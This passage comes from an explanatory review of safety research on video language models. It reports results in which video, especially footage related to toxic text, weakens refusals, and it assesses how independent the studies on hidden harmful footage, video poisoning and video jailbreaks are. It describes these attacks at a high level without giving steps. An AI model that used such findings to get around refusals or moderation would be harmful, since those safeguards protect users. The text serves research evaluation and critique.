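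Other findings from image models may not carry over to video models. Ye and colleagues warn that training a language model to handle images can erode its refusals, but Sun and colleagues found no such effect from the fine-tuning alone. Wang and colleagues tried to test whether video has this effect by pairing 100 harmful requests with blank videos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o each refused 92% of the requests, and Video-ChatGPT refused 39%. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding video can weaken the refusals of some open models. But they do not compare each model with the language model it was built from, so that language model could already have had Video-ChatGPT's weakness.

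The content of the video made more difference. When Wang and colleagues paired toxic text with videos, the average safety score was 71 with a blank video, 73 with an unrelated one and 62 with one on the same subject as the text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score fell from 75 with a blank video to 35 with a related one. An image-safety test that uses unrelated pictures could easily miss this effect.

The gap in benchmarks is also narrowing. By July 2026, Zhang and colleagues could draw on three public benchmarks for *V-DEAL*, and *HarmVideoBench* had appeared a month earlier. Platforms may have much better evidence, because they can test complete moderation systems on real uploads. They also have a good reason to keep details of successful attacks private. Unpublished tests can protect users, but outsiders can't use them to check how well a platform is protected.

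### How independent are the main studies?

Much of the evidence that video language models miss harmful footage comes from a small group. Yuxin Cao and Wei Song co-wrote the original insertion study, the PoisonVID paper and DEFTEVAL. DEFTEVAL also reuses the attacks from the other two papers.

This is normal in a young field and is no reason to doubt the results, but it makes three papers with similar findings weaker support than three unconnected ones would be. If the original clips were unusually hard to recognise, or the yes-or-no question encouraged models to answer "no", the later work could have the same problem.

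Jailbreak research has a similar overlap: the four people who wrote VideoJail all worked on Trust-videoLLMs too, which used their attacks. But several teams using different videos and judges have found that video can weaken refusals, so that conclusion depends less on any one group. The most useful check on the hidden-footage findings would be for an unconnected team to repeat the insertion study with its own clips and the baseline tests that the original lacked.
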